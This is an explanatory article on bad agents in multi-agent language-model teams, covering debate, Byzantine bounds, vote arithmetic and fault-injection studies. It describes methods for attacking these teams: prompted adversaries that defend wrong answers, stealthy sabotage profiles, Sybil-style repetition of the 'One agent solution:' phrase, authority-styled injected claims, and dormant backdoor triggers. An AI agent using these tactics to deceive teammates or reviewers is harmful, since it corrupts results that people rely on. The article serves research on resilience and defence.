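# Malicious and Faulty Agents in Language-Model Teams and Debates

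## How language-model teams work and what a bad agent can do in them

A language-model team, or multi-agent system, is a group of language models that work on a shared task by sending one another text. Developers build such teams so that the members can check each other's answers, divide up a long job, or use different tools and instructions. The same messages also spread mistakes and falsehoods through the team. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warned that errors acceptable in a single system could compound across a network, and that developers were testing their systems in isolation even though they would soon interact. Since 2024, researchers have deliberately put erring or lying members into small teams to measure the harm and learn what contains it.

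### Agents, messages and rounds

An agent is a language model that has a role and instructions and that sends messages or takes actions as part of a group. Agents often have tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Several agents may run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. A message is text that a program copies from one agent's output into another agent's context, which is the text a model receives as input.

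Most experiments proceed in rounds. In each round, every agent reads what others wrote in the previous round and then writes again. The team's topology describes who reads whom, and researchers draw it as a graph with agents as points and the channels between them as lines. In a complete graph everyone reads everyone, while in a chain each agent reads only its predecessor. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) expresses this process as a formula in which an agent's context in round t is the union of its neighbours' outputs from round t − 1. If an agent writes a false claim in round 1, the claim is therefore in its neighbours' contexts in round 2. If they repeat it, it reaches their neighbours in round 3, and no step in the process checks whether it is true.

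A team also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the members' answers or scores into one group answer. Majority vote is the simplest.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, combined these parts into the collaborative debate, which is now the standard experimental team. Each agent first answers the question alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. After a set number of rounds, a vote or a judge decides the final answer. Three copies of the then-current ChatGPT, debating for two rounds, reached 81.8% accuracy on short arithmetic problems. A single agent reached 67.0% and a majority vote without discussion 69.0%, so most of the gain came from reading the other answers. In one multiple-choice example, the three agents first answered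 A, C and D, and after one exchange all three gave the correct answer, D.

In that debate, one agent persuaded the other two, and its answer happened to be right. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, ran the same kind of debate with one agent instructed to defend a wrong answer. In their example, the question is why C and C++ programs are prone to buffer overflows, a common security flaw. The correct answer is A, that the languages' standard functions do not check string boundaries. The adversary was told to argue for B, a missing storage check in external memory, and the program repeated this instruction every round so that the other agents could not persuade it to change its answer. All three agents ran on GPT-3.5.

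| | Adversary | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | B | A | A | A |
| Round 2 | B | B | A | B |
| Round 3 | B | B | B | B |

Agent 1 switched to B first, saying it was the "more encompassing" explanation. Agent 2 kept to A for another round, then switched too, by which time both messages in its prompt favoured B. Neither agent broke its instructions, which were to use the other agents' reasoning as advice. Du and colleagues had already observed that their models were fairly agreeable, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

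### The common forms of team

Debate among equals is one of several ways to organise a team of agents. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) lists CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT, ChatDev and AgentVerse among the software frameworks that organise agents around a shared task. Teams built with such frameworks mostly follow a few patterns.

In a pipeline, each agent passes its work to the next. One drafts a plan, another writes the code, and a third tests it. Later agents build on any early error and may never see the original request. In a group of peers, all members work on the same question and read each other's work, in no fixed order. In a team with a manager, often called an orchestrator, one agent splits the task, sends the parts to workers and assembles the results. A bad worker can spoil its own part, and more if the manager passes the result along, whereas a bad manager can misdirect everyone. Finally,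 two debaters may argue before a judge who takes no side and makes the decision.

Any of these teams may also have a shared memory that several agents read from and write to, such as a scratchpad, a blackboard or a retrieval database. A note left there can influence agents that never exchanged a message with its author.

### Two meanings of "debate"

In AI safety, "debate" can also mean a different procedure, older than Du and colleagues'. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which Irving and colleagues presented as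 an empirical question.

In the original debate game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Later experiments usually assign the sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a true statement to defend and another copy a false one, with three turns each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not statistically significant.

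A debater who argues for a falsehood in this setting is doing its assigned job. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that lying in these experiments just means defending the position labelled incorrect, which the model may believe is true. The judge is protected by knowing that one side is wrong and by hearing an equally capable opponent argue against the falsehood. Members of a collaborative debate lack both protections. The agents who hear the liar also vote on the answer, and none of them is assigned to rebut the others.

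Some protocols combine collaboration with debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the arguing models work step by step towards a consensus to help a less capable judge. Compared with adversarial debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average and slightly hurt the stronger ones.

### How an agent goes bad

A bad agent is any member whose output harms the group's result. It is faulty if it errs without aiming at a particular outcome, and malicious if someone or something has chosen its messages to bring about a wrong or harmful outcome. An honest agent follows its instructions and tries to get the task right, but it is also a faulty agent if its mistakes harm the result.

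Weak models are the most obvious source of faults. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, built teams with four strong members, two weak ones and one adversary. The weak members ran GPT-3.5, and about 25% of their initial answers on competition mathematics were correct, compared with about 80% for the strong members. Capable models also hallucinate, meaning they produce statements with no basis in fact, and other agents receive these in the same confident prose as everything else.

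An agent can be made malicious at several points, often without the team's owner knowing. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, groups the possible sources of attack by their place in the system: the developer, the operator who deploys the agent, the user, a peer agent, a supplier of models or tools, and the surrounding environment. A hostile operator can write hostile instructions directly. Attacks from the environment use injected instructions, which are commands hidden in a web page or document that the agent reads while working. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, attribute such attacks to a failure to separate commands from content. Both arrive as text, and a model can mistake one for the other. This weakness matters particularly in teams, because messages from other agents are also text in the model's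 context. A supplier can tamper with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and train in a response that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Chu notes that standard safety training does not remove such triggers, so the agent may pass every test and work honestly for months.

Experimenters usually create a bad agent deliberately rather than wait for one to arise. Most use a prompted adversary, an ordinary model instructed to mislead the group, like the one in the buffer-overflow debate. A trained adversary is harder to build because it requires optimising the messages, for example by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from reward which messages succeed.

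### What a bad agent can do

A bad agent can act only through the channels its team provides. Any bad agent can send false text, such as a wrong answer, an invented fact or a flawed derivation. If messages carry a confidence score, it can falsify that too, and the adversary in Lee and colleagues' experiments always reported full confidence. It can also stay silent, so that a worker's part is missing or too few votes are cast. If it can write to shared memory, it can leave false records for other agents to retrieve.

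An agent with private channels can also tell different members different things, which computer scientists call equivocation. The honest members then disagree about what the agent said, and may suspect each other. Debates in the style of Du and colleagues prevent this, because one program copies the same answer to every reader.

In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as several. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argued that redundancy protects a network only while each participant counts once, and that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can nearly always pass for many. The usual prompt in language-model debates introduces each colleague's answer with the phrase "One agent solution:". In the attack described in *MAD-Spear* (2025), a compromised agent repeats that phrase several times within its own message, so that several colleagues seem to have independently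 reached the same false answer. False membership can also occur across whole platforms. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. One person may run many agents for innocent reasons, but the number of agents on such a platform is poor evidence of how many independent parties agree.

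### Byzantine agents and the one-third bound

Computer scientists studied unreliable members of a group long before language models existed. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport considered processors that must agree on one another's values, such as clock readings, even when an unknown few of them lie or refuse to send messages. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), the same researchers retold this as a story about generals camped around an enemy city, some of them traitors, and the problem is still known by that name.

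A Byzantine agent is a member that may deviate from the protocol in any way, by accident or on purpose. The definition leaves out motive so that a guarantee against Byzantine agents covers both a broken component and a clever saboteur. Lee and colleagues adapt it to language models by counting a member as Byzantine if it ignores the protocol or if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers. Their reason is that the remaining agents cannot tell the two kinds apart.

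The classical result is that, without signed messages, the loyal members can be certain of agreeing only if fewer than one third of all members are Byzantine. A group therefore needs at least 3m + 1 members to withstand m Byzantine members, which means four members for one and seven for two. A group of three cannot withstand any. Suppose one lieutenant receives an order to attack from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports having heard an order to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, because the messages look the same in both cases. Unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit because a lieutenant can no longer alter an order when passing it on.

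The theorem is about agreement, and a group can agree on something false. Its conditions are that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal. Both can hold when a loyal commander gives a bad order. The bound also has little bearing on a debate in which one program distributes identical copies of every answer and counts the votes, because no agent can tell different agents different things. Amayuelas and colleagues saw accuracy fall from round to round in groups of six with one liar, even though one in six is well under a third.

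### How researchers measure the damage

Accuracy drop is the fall in the share of questions that the group answers correctly, and researchers measure it from two baselines. One is the same team without a bad agent, which shows the bad agent's full effect. The other is the first round of the attacked debate, which researchers compare with the last round to isolate the effect of the discussion, because in the first round the adversary has already cast a wrong vote but the other agents have not read its arguments.

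That wrong vote alone can greatly reduce the group's accuracy. Amayuelas and colleagues consider three agents that are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If one agent is always wrong, the majority is right only when both of the others are. The probability then falls by almost 26 percentage points, to 0.8² = 0.64, even if the bad agent persuades no one.

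Real debates do not follow this arithmetic closely. In one test, three copies of GPT-3.5, one of them acting as the adversary, debated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. The two honest agents began with 60% and 63% of answers correct. If they were right independently of each other and the adversary was always wrong, the initial majority vote would have been correct on 38% of questions, but it was correct on 56%. Copies of one model probably tend to be right on the same questions, and the adversary gave the correct answer 18% of the time, against its instructions. Discussion then lowered the vote's accuracy to 26% by the third round.

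Change in agreement with the adversary measures how far the other agents moved toward the adversary's answers. For each round, the researcher finds the share of other agents whose answer matches the adversary's on each question and averages it over all questions. The first round's average is then subtracted from the last round's. In the same MMLU debates, agreement rose from 0.325 to 0.600, a change of +0.275. A rise in agreement together with a fall in accuracy suggests that the adversary persuaded the other agents. If accuracy fell while agreement stayed flat, the adversary would more likely have confused them into different errors.

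Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker succeeds, but papers define success differently. Some count any wrong group answer, while others count only the particular wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Amayuelas and colleagues count an attack as successful when the adversary gets other models to change their answers. Looser criteria produce higher rates. If a study includes questions the group would have missed anyway, its rate will also include failures the attacker did not cause.

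Resilience is the share of its normal performance that a group keeps when it contains bad agents. The accuracy of the three voters above falls from 0.896 to 0.64, so their resilience is 71%. Resilience does not show how well a group performed to begin with. A team that falls from 90% to 63% and one that falls from 50% to 35% both have a resilience of 70%, but only the first is still right more than half the time.

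## Random errors and targeted deception

An agent can harm its team by accident or on purpose, and a team that copes with accidental errors may still be vulnerable to deliberate ones. A malicious agent differs from a faulty one in that it chooses what to write partly for the likely effect on the team. The two would therefore respond differently if the team changed. For example, if the reviewer in a coding team starts to catch loops that run one step too far, a faulty programmer will keep writing them, whereas a malicious one has reason to switch to an error that the reviewer still misses.

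"Random" here means only that nobody planned the error. Random errors can still be predictable, and several agents can make the same one. A malicious agent may target one particular wrong answer, or it may have instructions to make the team fail in any way it can.

### Cases near the line

Lee and colleagues divide their Byzantine agents into faulty ones, such as weak models, which follow the protocol but answer wrongly, and adversarial ones, which abandon it. Faulty agents still count as honest, and Lee and colleagues call them temporarily Byzantine because good answers from neighbours may correct them.

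Lee and colleagues distinguish adversaries by whether they obey the protocol, which is not quite the same as whether they push a particular wrong answer. The adversary in their experiments lies about its confidence, but it gives stored answers from a weak model, which were not chosen to favour one wrong option. This may be why adversaries did no more damage than weak agents in one of their tests, on 30 competition mathematics problems. The test began with a team of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, and then replaced the two weak agents with adversaries. When agents judged each other's answers for themselves and ignored claimed confidence, the team's vote was right on 80% to 90% of problems before the change and 83% to 93% after it, depending on the network.

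An agent that hallucinates confidently is also faulty, however convincing it sounds. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, produced a similar agent by giving one of three debaters a false passage about the question. Another model had written the passage to mislead, but the debater treated it as background and argued in good faith. It disagreed with a given fellow debater in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an agent without the passage. Debaters who disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than any other dissenter's, so it did harm mainly by disagreeing so often. The comparison of adoption rates is demanding, because the other dissenters usually had the right answer.

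Errors that escape notice are no proof of malice either. Random bit errors in the hardware that runs a model can leave its output fluent and correctly formatted while changing what it does. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives examples from Qwen3.6-27B, including a misread number and an unjustified change to a transaction. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between agents that were all working properly. Of 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share rose to 76.2% when a message had lost part of its content, because the receiving agent carried on with what was left.

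An agent instructed to make errors stealthily counts as deceptive rather than randomly faulty, even if nobody has given it a target. Because it has to hide its errors, it chooses them by predicting which ones the other agents will miss.

### Five voters and four options

The result of a vote depends only on how often the voters are wrong and whether their wrong votes go to the same answer. A small calculation separates these two effects.

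Suppose five agents choose among four options. Each is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and picks each of the three wrong options with probability 0.1. The option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Three or more correct votes always win, which happens with probability 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837. Exactly two votes are correct with probability 0.132, and the result then depends on how the other three votes are split. In 2/9 of these cases, they go to three different options and the correct answer wins. In 2/3, two of them agree and tie with the correct answer, and in 1/9, all three agree and the wrong answer wins. Two correct votes therefore win in 2/9 + 1/3 = 5/9 of cases, which adds 0.073. One correct vote never wins, so the group is right about 91% of the time.

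Now two of the five voters guess at random among all four options. The group is right whenever the other three are all right. It is right in 75% of cases when two of them are right, and in 27% when only one is right. Weighted by how likely each case is, these contribute 0.343 + 0.331 + 0.051. Another 0.001 comes from the rare case in which the other three are all wrong but both guessers are right and their votes win. The group's total accuracy is about 73%.

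Two liars who always back the same wrong option do more damage. The correct answer wins outright only when all three honest voters choose it, which has probability 0.343. With probability 0.441, exactly two of them choose it and the third picks a wrong option. A third of the time, that is the liars' option, which then wins by three votes to two. Otherwise the vote is tied at two each, and the correct answer wins half of these ties. It therefore wins in a third of the cases where exactly two honest voters are right, and its total probability of winning is 0.343 + 0.147 = 0.490.

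| Two of the five voters | Group is right |
|---|---|
| are like the other three | 91% |
| are absent | 83% |
| guess at random | 73% |
| are always wrong, each choosing a wrong option at random | 59% |
| always back the same wrong option | 49% |

The gap between guessers and liars is 24 percentage points. About 14 of those points arise because liars are never right, while a guesser is right a quarter of the time. The other 10 arise because the liars agree with each other.

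The example makes the group look more reliable by spreading honest errors evenly, whereas real errors often cluster. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though no agent was malicious. Discussion can add to the clustering. According to *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), one plausible but wrong argument can lead several debaters to the same option.

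Clustering of honest errors increases the damage liars do far more than the damage guessers do. If every honest error in the five-voter example falls on one tempting option, five honest voters are right 84% of the time. Replacing two of them with guessers lowers that to 71%. Replacing two with liars who back the tempting option lowers it to 34%, because the group is then right only when all three remaining honest voters are right.

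Honest errors cluster more on some tasks than on others. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read hazard codes from web pages about chemicals. On substances with several codes, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. When Gemini failed, it returned no codes, while Qwen left one out. A vote among the models on each code failed in only 1 of 70 runs. The test covered only seven such substances, but the unplanned errors mostly cancelled out, as the even-spread assumption would predict.

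### Two ways to make an agent err

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced two methods for producing faults on demand, which later work has reused. The paper tested them on six team designs and four tasks: writing code, solving arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating, and judging which of two texts is better. Each team had one faulty agent, and the other agents were not warned about it.

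AutoTransform rewrites an agent's profile, the text that gives it its role. A language model identifies the agent's task from the profile, lists ways to get the task wrong that other agents are unlikely to notice, and writes these into a new profile that otherwise keeps the agent's functions. The agent then produces errors on its own.

AutoInject corrupts an agent's messages on their way to the other agents, without changing the agent itself. The experimenter sets P_m, the probability that a given message is corrupted, and P_e, the share of lines or sentences altered within a corrupted message. A language model writes the replacement text. By default P_m is 1.0 and P_e is 0.2, so every message contains errors in a fifth of its lines or sentences.

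AutoInject lets researchers control the error rate, which AutoTransform does not. When Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform to ask for syntax errors in 20% of an agent's lines of code, GPT-3.5 put them in 1.6% on average. When they asked for 40%, the rate averaged 9.5%, with individual results ranging from none to 90%.

Huang and colleagues call both kinds of agent "faulty", but an AutoTransform agent is instructed to hide its errors, which makes it a malicious agent without a target. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) creates a targeted attacker for comparison by adding an instruction to AutoTransform to keep to one chosen wrong answer. AutoInject is closer to a fault. A model writes the errors on purpose, but they are inserted into randomly chosen messages and are not adapted to the team's reactions. The agent whose messages are corrupted remains honest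 and will try to repair them if another agent complains.

The two methods did similar damage to teams running on GPT-3.5, whose average score across tasks fell from 54.3 to 42.9 with AutoTransform and 42.2 with AutoInject. With GPT-4o, the score fell from 67.5 to 49.3 with AutoTransform but only to 56.2 with AutoInject. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-3.5 being worse at sabotage. It lost track of its instructions as the conversation grew, complied when other agents asked for corrections, and sometimes could not find an error subtle enough to satisfy the instruction to be stealthy. GPT-4o followed the same instructions more faithfully. The two methods probably produced different numbers of errors, so the figures do not isolate the effect of stealth, and both models are now several generations old. The results still suggest that a more capable model does more harm when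 prompted to act as an adversary, even when the honest agents are equally capable.

The two methods produced different kinds of errors when a team of two GPT-3.5 agents wrote a Snake game. With AutoTransform, the game started, but the snake moved too fast and the left arrow sent it upwards. With AutoInject, the game didn't run at all because a start-up command was missing, which anyone who tried to launch it would notice.

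### How often, how densely and what kind

Huang and colleagues varied P_m and P_e on the code-writing task, using GPT-3.5. The scores below are the percentage of 164 programming problems solved, averaged over the six team designs. The third column is the product of the two settings, which estimates how much of the agent's output was corrupt.

| Messages corrupted (P_m) | Lines corrupted in each (P_e) | Corrupt lines overall | Problems solved |
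|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0% | 64.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 60.6% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 52.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 53.1% |
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 53.8% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 39.1% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 29.9% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 22.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that having more faulty messages hurts more than having more errors in each one, but the table only partly supports this. When 8% of lines are corrupt, spreading the errors over more messages makes no difference. At 12%, it lowers the score by an extra six points. They attribute this to other agents noticing that a message full of errors looks wrong and asking for a new one. Three of the six teams did slightly better when P_e rose from 40% to 60% in a fifth of the messages. This protection has limits, because denser errors lowered the score steeply when every message was corrupt.

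The type of error also matters. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language, so the code will not run. A semantic error leaves valid code that does the wrong thing, such as a loop that starts at 1 when it should start at 0. When every message was corrupted, teams solved an average of 39.1% of problems with semantic errors and 47.8% with syntactic ones. The gap was largest for a team that ran its code through an external compiler. That team solved 75.6% of problems with syntactic errors, almost its normal score, and 40.9% with semantic ones. Two of the six teams did better with semantic errors than with syntactic ones.

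A bad agent can also lie about its work while leaving the error visible. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a function should report whether a bank balance ever drops below zero, but it always returns "False". A reviewing agent spotted the bug, but approved the code when the same faulty line carried a comment saying the bug had been corrected. All six teams were vulnerable to this trick. The reviewers gave more weight to the description than to the code, and AutoTransform agents exploited this.

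Newer models provide further evidence that an agent's error rate alone is a poor guide to the harm it does. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four agents running on GPT-5.4-mini cook soup together in a video game. One agent had a hidden instruction that made it misbehave about 30% of the time. In some games it promised one thing and did another, in some it took over its colleagues' jobs, and in others it left half-prepared ingredients on inconvenient tables. Its colleagues blamed it by name in at least 88% of games with each kind of misbehaviour. Teams served on average 5.9 soups when it broke promises, 6.2 when it took over jobs and 4.7 when it misplaced ingredients. Misplaced ingredients slowed everyone further down the line, and teams took longest to notice them.

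### Errors that improve the result

Some of Huang and colleagues' teams did better with corrupted messages than without. In text comparison, a GPT-3.5 team of two debaters and a judge had the largest gain, 12.1%. The largest gain with GPT-4o was 4.2%, from a team of the same design writing code. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for these gains.

One is double checking, in which a conspicuous error leads another agent to send the work back, and the author may repair other mistakes while fixing it. In the paper's example, an agent had written a Fibonacci function that returned the wrong first value, which no agent had noticed. AutoInject then added a second error nearby. Another agent flagged only the added error, but the rewritten function had neither.

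The other explanation is divergent thinking. Debaters that run on the same model tend to repeat each other, and a strange claim can move a stalled discussion in a new direction. Du and colleagues observed that more stubborn debaters reached better answers, which fits this explanation.

Double checking has the more direct support because it appears in the transcript. It also fits the finding that corrupted messages helped in ten combinations of task, team and model, while AutoTransform helped in one, since an agent that hides its errors gives colleagues no reason to look again. The gains may be partly chance, however, because the text-comparison task had only 80 items and the arithmetic task 50. A team that wants the benefit can also ask for a second look directly, as Huang and colleagues' remedies do with a Challenger instruction and an Inspector agent.

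### Accident and deception in 2026 experiments

A clean comparison would hold the number of errors fixed and vary only whether someone had chosen them for effect. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came close by inserting the same false claim into a team's messages in different wording. In teams built with AutoGen, the claim reached the final product in at most 5% of tasks when it was stated plainly, and in 95% to 100% when the message made it look like an instruction from someone in authority. Across six frameworks, the plain version's success rate mostly stayed near zero, though it reached 47% in one set of rule-bound calculations. The authoritative version succeeded in at least 85% of tasks in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

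The attacker's advantage in these tests came from how the false information was presented, and an honest mistake can be presented the same way by accident. Xie and colleagues also placed an outdated notice about a data source in the standing instructions of a team's first agent, to imitate stale project information. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it. An error that enters through a trusted channel can apparently spread as far as a deliberate lie. But agents are built to obey their instructions, so this test is weak evidence of how an ordinary slip in conversation would spread.

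Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, compared how often a team fails when all its agents are honest and when one lies. Five agents each saw part of a story in which people move an object around, and together had to work out where it ended up. All five reported truthfully in one version, while in the other an agent that had seen the final move gave a false account and defended it. Yan and colleagues ran 120 stories on each of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, with little or no extended reasoning, and counted only the votes of the other four agents. A majority of those four found the true location in 72.5% of runs when all five agents were truthful and in 14.2% when one lied.

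The teams also failed in different ways. Honest teams failed in 99 of 360 runs, mostly by ending undecided. Deceived teams failed 309 times, and in about half of those cases the majority settled on the location the liar had chosen. Deceived teams may have failed more often partly because they lacked the liar's true evidence, which they needed. A silent colleague would also have withheld that evidence, but would not have given the others a reason to agree on one particular wrong location. Such agreement is more dangerous than indecision for anyone who acts on the team's answer, because indecision is at least a sign that something is wrong.

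## How structure, role and network position change the damage

A bad agent's place in the team affects how much harm it does. The liar in Yan and colleagues' stories, for example, had evidence that its teammates needed and could get nowhere else. Studies of this question often conflate structure, role and position. A team's structure is its overall pattern, such as a pipeline or a debate before a judge. An agent's role is its job, such as planning, coding or reviewing. Its position is its point in the graph of who reads whose output.

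Structure, role and network position tend to change together. For example, the product manager in a software pipeline sets the requirements and also writes first, so every later agent builds on its work. An experimenter who corrupts the product manager in one run and the coder in another changes both role and position, and so cannot tell from the scores which one mattered.

### A ranking of structures

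Huang and colleagues compared three team structures, each represented by two existing systems, and used AutoTransform and AutoInject to corrupt one agent at a time. In the linear systems, MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, messages travel one way. MetaGPT imitates a software company with five agents, and Self-collaboration passes work from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In the flat systems, Camel and SPP, agents talk back and forth. Camel pairs a User that gives instructions with an Assistant that carries them out, while SPP has one model play two to five characters. The hierarchical systems, MAD and AgentVerse, combine one-way and two-way messages. MAD has two debaters and a judge, and AgentVerse has four agents, including a planner, a solver and a critic. In the main tests, the corrupted agent was always one that did the work itself, such as a coder or a debater.

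Hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7, averaged over four tasks, two models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and both methods of corruption. The order was the same for each model and method, but the gaps varied. Linear teams lost about 17 points with GPT-3.5 and 37 when AutoTransform corrupted an agent running on GPT-4o.

The paper's conclusion reports losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams, while its abstract reports 5.5%. The conclusion's figures are proportional losses for GPT-3.5 alone, whose score of 53.0 fell by 6.4 points with AutoTransform and by 4.9 with AutoInject. The abstract's figure is a loss in points and covers both models.

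Huang and colleagues also tested teams using Llama-3.1-70B. With AutoTransform, hierarchical teams lost 9.2 points, flat teams 37.8 and linear teams 61.9. With AutoInject, the losses were 20.5, 40.2 and 35.1 respectively, so hierarchical teams still lost the least, but flat teams lost more than linear ones.

### Does hierarchy itself protect?

The ranking looks less reliable in the results for single systems. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that GPT-3.5 teams solved before and after AutoInject, at its default settings, corrupted one agent's messages.

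| System | Structure | Corrupted agent | Normal | Corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | linear | coder | 50.0 | 26.8 | 54% |
| Self-collaboration | linear | coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 54% |
| Camel | flat | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 47% |
| SPP | flat | programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 53% |
| MAD | hierarchical | debater | 62.2 | 53.7 | 86% |
| AgentVerse | hierarchical | solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 68% |

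AgentVerse and MetaGPT both lost 23.2 points, but AgentVerse started higher and so kept a larger share of its score. Most of the hierarchical advantage here came from MAD. The flat teams lost slightly more than the linear ones, averaging about 32 points against 29. On the other three tasks, the linear and flat structures had only one system each, because Self-collaboration and SPP only write code. The systems also differ in their prompts and number of agents, which could affect the scores.

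In MAD, two debaters answer the same question, so when one is corrupt the judge still receives an answer from the other. When the only coder in a pipeline is corrupt, the tester has no second program to choose. Huang and colleagues partly attribute the result to this, because the agent at the top sees several versions of the answer. This protection does not require a hierarchy. A pipeline with two coders and an agent that picks the better program would also have it, but none of the six systems is built like that.

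The paper's formal definition of a hierarchy does not settle what counts as one. It requires a tree in which one root agent receives no messages and every other agent receives messages from exactly one agent. A simple pipeline meets this definition, but MAD does not, because its debaters answer each other and its judge receives messages from both. The paper classifies Camel as flat, even though Camel's User agent gives all the orders and the paper elsewhere calls that agent "higher-level".

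An additional experiment in the same paper offers a fairer comparison. Huang and colleagues built two teams of four GPT-3.5 agents. In one, a leader coordinated three workers (a star graph), and in the other, all four agents exchanged answers (a complete graph). Of the 50 arithmetic problems, the star solved 18 normally, 15 with AutoTransform and 14 with AutoInject. The complete graph solved 14, 10 and 8. The star kept more of its performance, but the differences are only a few problems each. Huang and colleagues credit the leader with stopping errors from spreading, though a corrupt leader would be unlikely to do this.

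### Planners, managers and workers

Huang and colleagues compared roles by corrupting either an agent that gives instructions or one that follows them in the same system. MetaGPT solved 22.0% of programming problems with a corrupt product manager and 26.8% with a corrupt coder. Camel solved 25.3% with a corrupt User and 29.3% with a corrupt Assistant. They conclude that corrupt agents do more damage when they hand out tasks, because agents assigned to follow instructions have difficulty recognising bad ones.

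Both gaps are in the same direction, but each is only about seven or eight problems out of 164. The comparison may also mix two methods. The paper describes it as a test of AutoTransform, but the scores for the coder and the Assistant are the same as their AutoInject scores in the table above, so they may have been carried over. On code with GPT-3.5, teams scored almost six points higher on average under AutoTransform than under AutoInject, so a mix-up would more likely have hidden part of the role effect than created it.

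A test with two corrupt agents gives stronger evidence about planners. AgentVerse normally solved 14 of the 50 arithmetic problems. With AutoInject, it solved 10 when only the solver was corrupt, 7 when the solver and critic were, and 6 when the solver and planner were. With AutoTransform, it solved 8, 7 and 1 in the same three arrangements. The planner did much more harm than the critic only under AutoTransform, when its instructions told it to produce hidden errors. The solver may still be able to use a plan with a few wrong sentences, but a planner instructed to mislead can set the whole team working on the wrong problem.

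Attackers can also adapt to an agent's role. *MASTER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for testing such attacks in seven fields, including healthcare and financial services. The attacker first probes the team for information, then uses it to choose harmful traits for the team's agents. A language model chooses each team's topology from a fixed list to suit the user's request, so differences between fields could be partly due to topology.

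### Position in the graph

Researchers describe an agent's position in the network with standard measures. Out-degree is the number of agents that read its messages, and in-degree is the number of agents whose messages it reads. Betweenness measures how many of the shortest routes between other agents pass through it. Distance from the final answer is the number of steps a message must take to get from the agent to whoever makes the decision.

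Out-degree alone is a poor guide to harm. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical team of ten in which one agent sends a false message and the others send true ones. The third column gives the false message's share of what each reader receives from colleagues, and the last column multiplies that share by the number of readers.

| Place of the bad agent | Readers | False share per reader | Product |
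|---|---|---|---|
| In a complete graph | 9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| In a ring | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| In a chain, anywhere but the end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At the edge of a star | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| At the centre of a star | 9 | 1 | 9 |

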